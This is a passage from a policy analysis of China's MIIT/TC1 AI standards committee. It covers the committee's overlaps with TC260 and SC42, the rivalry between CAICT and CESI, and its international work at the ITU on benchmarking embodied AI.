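The project on the Model Context Protocol, if it is the committee's, would be the closest to TC260's work. TC260's draft already has provisions on how an agent calls tools, and SC42 is writing a guidance document on the same subject. A developer could end up with three official texts about one function. They might fit together, with TC260 setting the minimum requirements, SC42 the interface and MIIT/TC1 the security details of a particular protocol, but they may not use the same terms. It may help that China Mobile, which leads TC260's draft, is also a drafter of MIIT/TC1's standard on agentic AI.

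Some participants in TC260's discussions argued that it was too early for binding rules because the technology was immature and the definition of an agent was still unclear. The unclear definition is a serious problem, because a company needs to know whether a mandatory standard covers its product. It is also a reason to have voluntary standards, which let people try out definitions and test methods with less harm if they turn out to be wrong. But agents are already on the market, and a voluntary standard gives no protection from a developer who ignores it.

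### Whether the timetable shows commitment

In early 2025 Concordia AI described the committee's industry standards as subordinate, but saw the level of detail and short timetable as promising signs that the committee meant to carry out its plan. Later events confirmed the standards' lower rank. When the government wanted binding requirements for agents and human-like AI, TC260 got the work.

The evidence on commitment is more mixed. The committee finalized its draft guide in only about four months, and MIIT was consulting on safety governance projects by November 2025. But none of the AI projects that MIIT gave the committee in March 2025, the same month as the draft guide, had a title about safety.

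The committee is not yet late, since two to three years from the draft guide would be between March 2027 and March 2028. Projects in the March 2025 plan seem to have taken about 20 months to reach approval. At that pace, the standard on threat intelligence would be ready in mid-2027 and the one on the Model Context Protocol in late 2027.

Interpretability looks more doubtful, because none of the known projects covers it. It is also probably the hardest of the four subjects to standardise, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is right. A project started in December 2026 that also took 20 months would finish after the original timetable ends. The committee's commitment is therefore clearer in the parts of the plan that resemble existing security work.

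### SC42, and the contest between CAICT and CESI

SC42 overlaps with MIIT/TC1 across much more of its programme. By December 2025, SC42 and a coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, had identified 344 standards for China's AI standards system, up from 280 in July. Of these, 136 were national standards and 208 industry standards, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Many of the 344 were only planned, so the total doesn't show how many standards SC42 has published.

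The committees have similar projects on several subjects. The left-hand column includes the risk management project that CAICT leads, which may or may not belong to MIIT/TC1.

| Subject | MIIT/TC1 or CAICT | SC42 |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption by companies | Method for assessing the maturity of large-model applications | Enterprise Intelligence Maturity Assessment Model |
| Agent platforms | Technical requirements for development platforms | General technical requirements for platforms |
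| Embodied intelligence | Published test method, YD/T 6770-2026 | Trustworthiness tests and a six-level grading scheme, in development |
| Risk management | Requirements for managing system risks | Published standard on assessing risk management capability, GB/T 46347-2025 |

The same companies often write standards for both SC42 and MIIT/TC1. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud lead the work on SC42's maturity model, which covers a company's strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. They are also drafters of MIIT/TC1's maturity method, and would have little to gain from two incompatible assessments.

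SC42's work also goes beyond general matters. Its risk management standard includes a method for calculating an AI product's risk level. In December 2025 it added three national standards on large models, covering general requirements, evaluation and service maturity. SC42 wrote them to support the government's rules on generative AI and synthetic content, so its standards also have a link to regulation that MIIT/TC1's lack. CESI calls the series China's first national evaluation framework for large models and says it will help ensure that the models' performance and safety comply with the law.

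SESEC, an outside observer, concluded from the committee's December 2025 plenary that MIIT/TC1 and SC42 might increasingly interact and possibly compete. It saw MIIT/TC1 as new, fast and ambitious, and SC42 as established, with a broad national programme and international influence. It gave no example of an open dispute.

SC42 is formally a national committee under the market regulator, but MIIT provides the chairman and three of the five vice-chairs of SC42's parent, TC28, according to the SESEC list of TC28's members. The competition is therefore not simply between ministries. None of the 114 people on the list is from CAICT, while CESI has a vice-chair on MIIT/TC1, so CESI has more say in CAICT's committee than CAICT has in TC28.

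Much of the contest is therefore between two MIIT institutes, CAICT and CESI, over whose standards and tests the industry will use. For testing, CAICT has its embodied intelligence laboratory, and CESI runs an open-source platform that checks whether AI hardware and software work together. SC42 planned to set up a test bed for the same purpose in 2026, and this subject is close to one of MIIT/TC1's 11 key areas. The institutes could push each other to work faster, but companies may have to pass similar tests twice. CAICT has complained that safety test results from different institutions are hard to compare.

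None of SESEC's reports on the three committees mentions a formal rule for dividing AI work among them. The closest substitute is the General Group, which coordinates the content of national AI standards and who is responsible for them, but SESEC does not describe it as having authority over MIIT/TC1's industry standards. The 2024 guidelines, which CSET translated, give MIIT and the CAC a shared plan for what China should standardise. The general restriction on writing an industry standard where a recommended national one exists could favour SC42. SC42's agent documents are only technical guidance for now, but its experts have said these may become recommended or even mandatory national standards.

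MIIT could settle many disputes between CAICT and CESI internally. Its science and technology department is responsible for every project in the March 2025 plan, whether it belongs to MIIT/TC1 or CESI, and one of the department's officials, Wei Wei, is a vice-chair of TC28. The department has less control over the boundary with TC260. CESI runs TC260's secretariat, but the CAC has its own reasons for deciding which AI safety standards should be mandatory.

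## What part does it play in China's international standards work?

The committee works internationally mainly through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU is developing a counterpart to one of the committee's industry standards, the test method for embodied intelligence. China's better-known AI standards come through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where SC42 and its host CESI are better placed than the committee.

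### Aims and targets

In its plan for founding the committee, MIIT told it to speed up China's work on international standards and cooperate more closely with the main bodies that write them.

The target of 20 international standards comes from the 2024 guidelines, which predate the committee. In CSET's translation of the final text, China is to "participate in the formulation of" at least that many by 2026. This target is easy to meet, since participating could mean little more than sending an expert to a working group. It also covers the whole country and all international bodies, so meeting it would be little evidence of what MIIT/TC1 had done.

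By June 2026, Fan Bin of MIIT was encouraging companies to work with ISO, the IEC and the ITU and to improve the quality of their proposals. He wanted good Chinese technology and established industrial practice to become international standards, as a "Chinese solution" for the world's AI development.

Fan was speaking at the launch of seven national standards for connecting AI agents, which SC42 promoted at its own event the following month. At that event, Liu Xiangang, CESI's vice-president, promised to be deeply involved in writing global rules for connecting agents, according to a Xinhua report on MIIT's plans. Liu is also a vice-chair of MIIT/TC1, but Fan's statement is better read as policy for the whole field than as a task for the committee.

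### Two routes, two institutes

ISO and the IEC write AI standards mainly through a joint subcommittee, which China's SC42 mirrors. In 2025 SC42 planned to take leading roles in standards on AI governance, trustworthiness and data, according to SESEC (2025). A SAMR official told Economic Daily that nearly 400 Chinese experts are registered in the two bodies' AI work and that several of them are project editors (*我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, 2026).

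The ITU's study groups write its standards, which are called Recommendations. Study Group 21 covers multimedia, content delivery and cable television, and leads the ITU's work on AI technologies such as machine learning and generative AI. CAICT heads the study group's Chinese counterpart, according to the World Internet Conference's *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* (2025).

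In that report, CAICT says it has promoted 100 international standards in this role, 53 of them published and 47 in progress. The ITU had published just over 120 AI standards by April 2025, so CAICT seems to be a major contributor. But "promoted" is vague, and the total probably includes work from before the committee existed. CAICT and China Telecom also led a resolution supporting AI standards for telecommunications, and the ITU adopted it at its 2024 standardization assembly.

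The rivalry between CAICT and CESI therefore extends to international bodies, with CAICT stronger at the ITU and CESI stronger at ISO and the IEC. The split is not complete, because CESI also has a link to robotics through Sun Chuanxing. SESEC notes that Sun, a deputy secretary-general of MIIT/TC8, is the main liaison for SC42's embodied intelligence group.

The ITU has a fast online approval procedure for technical standards and a slower one, with review by member states, for standards that touch on regulation. According to the World Internet Conference's report, an international standard usually takes two to four years. One ITU standard on embodied intelligence seems to have taken less than a year.

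The committee may also benefit from international work because revised Chinese rules allow ISO, IEC and ITU standards to become national standards, either unchanged or adapted. One of the committee's industry standards could in principle become the basis for an ITU standard, which China could then adopt as a national standard, a rank above an industry standard. There is no sign yet that the committee has tried this.

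### The embodied intelligence project at the ITU

According to SESEC, the committee announced at the December 2025 plenary that the ITU's Study Group 21 had also accepted the committee's test method as a project. The ITU's records do not mention the committee, but the announcement closely matches one project, F.BA-EAI, described in *Framework for benchmarking and assessment of embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The project's four supporters, CAICT, Huawei, Ant Group and Peng Cheng National Laboratory, are all Chinese.

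The ITU registered the project on 9 September 2025, more than six months before the release of the Chinese standard, which CGTN (2026) reported in late March. CAICT was therefore working on both texts at the same time and could keep them consistent.

The ITU draft divides testing into five stages, from choosing what to measure to calculating the results. Testers would assess a system's basic and advanced capabilities, its robustness, and how well it handles new situations. The metrics include the share of tasks completed, how often a person has to step in, and energy use. None of the listed metrics measures harm to people or property.

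In June 2026 CAICT and the State Grid Corporation of China submitted *Proposed updates for Consent* (2026) for the ITU study group's July meeting. Consent means the group considers a draft ready for the final round of comments. The group probably did not give consent, because when the ITU updated the project's entry on 4 September, the draft was still "under study" and due in December 2027. The ITU's overview page *Embodied AI* lists the document with the year 2025, which could wrongly suggest that it is finished.

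Two related ITU standards are further along:

| ITU document | Subject | Known Chinese backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.BA-EAI | Benchmarking embodied AI | CAICT, Huawei, Ant Group, Peng Cheng National Laboratory | Under study in September 2026 |
| F.748.66 | Requirements and framework for embodied AI | MIIT, Harbin Institute of Technology and Peng Cheng Laboratory, if the early proposal is the same project | Approved 14 December 2025 |
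| F.748.77 | Assessing foundation models | Not identified | Approved 14 December 2025 |

The second row relies on matching a proposal to an approved text by title. The ministry and its partners submitted the proposal, ITU's *Requirements and architecture for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025), on 2 January 2025. The approved text, ITU's *Requirements and framework for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025), defines embodied AI and sets out technical requirements. The proposal was submitted six days after the committee's first meeting, so it is unlikely to have started there.

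The standard on foundation models has criteria for performance, reliability and security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. In December 2026 Yao Jia, a deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, told Economic Daily that the ministry had guided Chinese organisations in ITU work on both subjects, but did not credit the committee with either. F.BA-EAI is thus the only international project with a documented link to MIIT/TC1.

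Yao said the ministry would use the Chinese counterpart groups to propose further standards on testing AI in industrial settings, data and benchmarks for embodied intelligence, and multi-agent coordination. The committee already has Chinese projects on embodied benchmarks and multi-agent coordination, which would be natural starting points.

### The World Internet Conference report and the standards database

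Wei Kai, the committee's secretary-general, and John Higgins of an international AI governance association also led a broader study of AI standards, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2025. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, founded in 2022 by the mobile industry association GSMA, two Chinese internet bodies, Alibaba, Tencent and a Chinese laboratory.

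Contributors to the study included staff from the ITU, the British Standards Institution, SESEC and Nokia's Chinese joint venture. Most of the rest came from Chinese companies and institutes, and the drafting team came from CAICT and the conference. The study can fairly be called international, but CAICT had the most control over the text.

The report identifies four obstacles to global standards:

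- AI develops faster than standards bodies can work.
- The supply chain is complex, and chipmakers, model developers and users want different things.
- The major economies disagree about governance, with the EU relying on law and the United States on industry self-regulation.
- Developing countries lack the computing power, data and specialists to take much part.

It mainly recommends that the international bodies meet regularly, find overlaps in their plans and run joint projects. They should also help developing countries with travel costs, training and translated documents. It recommends that governments publish national plans, pay for experts to attend meetings and set up joint research on subjects such as privacy and control of AI.

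The report also recommends that governments try out regional, industry and association standards first, and seek wider adoption once these have worked in practice. This suits MIIT/TC1, whose industry standards are trials of this kind. However, the committee did not wait for such results with its embodied intelligence standard. The ITU project began before the Chinese text was published.

A month after the report, the committee released its Global AI Standards Database, which lists over 840 international and 200 domestic standards, and a terminology database of more than 1,200 terms. These could help drafters avoid duplicating existing work or using a term in a new sense. SESEC does not explain what counts as an AI standard in the database. The ITU has about 120, and the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee had published 37 by August 2025, so the committee must have used a broad definition or drawn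 on many other bodies to reach 840. The total does not show how many of the standards China wrote.

### The count of 78 China-led standards

On 24 November 2026, the market regulator, SAMR, announced that China had led work on 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Fifteen technical bodies took part in work on the second group, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026).

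The count of 78 does not show what MIIT/TC1 contributed. SAMR's official presented the figures as work in ISO and the IEC, so they apparently exclude the ITU projects. Because the Chinese verb also covers standards still in development, fewer than 78 may have been published. For the same reasons, adding the 78 to CAICT's 100 would not give a reliable total.

The regulator's favourite example, ISO/IEC 5259-4, has little to do with the committee either. The Chinese company iFlyTek led this standard on managing data quality for machine learning, which came out in 2024, before the committee had done any work. Lin (2026) reported in *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* that the EU had adopted it as an important basis for assessing whether AI systems comply with the rules.

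Adoption is plausible, because 12 of the 15 AI standards that the responsible European committee had published by June 2025 came from ISO and the IEC. It is less certain that the standard would be an important basis for compliance, because the committee's chairman said in July 2025 that Europe would keep developing standards better suited to its own law.

Some of the safety work also takes place at ISO and IEC. Lin says China and several other countries are writing a guide to handling the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning. Economic Daily reports a Chinese proposal on the security of services that run large models. Neither account mentions MIIT/TC1.

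### How open the committee is to foreign companies

No known rule bars foreign companies from the committee. Neither its founding plan nor the ministry's 2026 plan for a smart manufacturing committee specifies the nationality of members. The 2026 plan refers to general measures for managing MIIT's standards committees, which presumably also apply to MIIT/TC1. Those measures or MIIT/TC1's charter may set out detailed membership conditions, but Jiemian's account of the charter does not describe any.

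In practice, at least some companies with foreign owners can help write standards, such as Siemens's Chinese subsidiary. Arm China, a joint venture linked to the British chip designer Arm, says in the World Internet Conference's report that it takes part in MIIT/TC1's work on on-device AI. The AIIA also has "domestic and international members", according to SESEC.

No foreign company is known to be among the committee's 41 members. A foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary can probably comment on a draft standard that affects its products, but has little say over which standards the committee writes.

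Foreign companies and governments can also object to a draft or propose changes through the ITU, but by then CAICT and its partners have already chosen the structure and the tests. Only registered ITU users can read the June 2026 draft of F.BA-EAI, so a company outside the ITU may not see the text until late in the process.

### Cooperation or a race

Chinese officials present this work as cooperation. SAMR describes the standards as public goods for the world, and foreign experts do take part. In February 2026 Study Group 21 set up a focus group (a forum for early research) on embodied AI. Its October meeting in Hangzhou drew nearly 400 experts from 43 countries, including the United States, Britain and South Korea, according to *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (Zhang and Cui, 2026). South Korea had already submitted *Proposal for the efficient standard development work on embodied AI* (ITU, 2026),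 on how the two groups should work together.

SESEC saw in the committee a "clear ambition to become a leading and internationally influential force", but it meant as a rival to SC42 and did not describe a strategic race between China and Europe. Some evidence does support that stronger view. The SAMR official said China was moving from active participation to leadership, and Wei Kai hopes a common robot test will help Chinese exports. All the named sponsors of F.BA-EAI are Chinese, as is everyone known to have written the early proposal on embodied AI.

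The cooperative account is therefore better supported by attendance at meetings than by authorship of standards. The idea of a race fits China's stated ambitions, but the committee has achieved little towards them so far. Its one known international project is unfinished, and other ITU members can still change it. European countries also have considerable influence, with 34 national standards bodies in the European system and broad voting rights in the international organisations.

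Comparing the final ITU text with the Chinese standard, YD/T 6770-2026, would help test the claim of cooperation. Substantial changes to the tests or metrics by the ITU's members would support it. If the two texts are nearly identical, the foreign experts who came to Hangzhou will have had little influence on the result.
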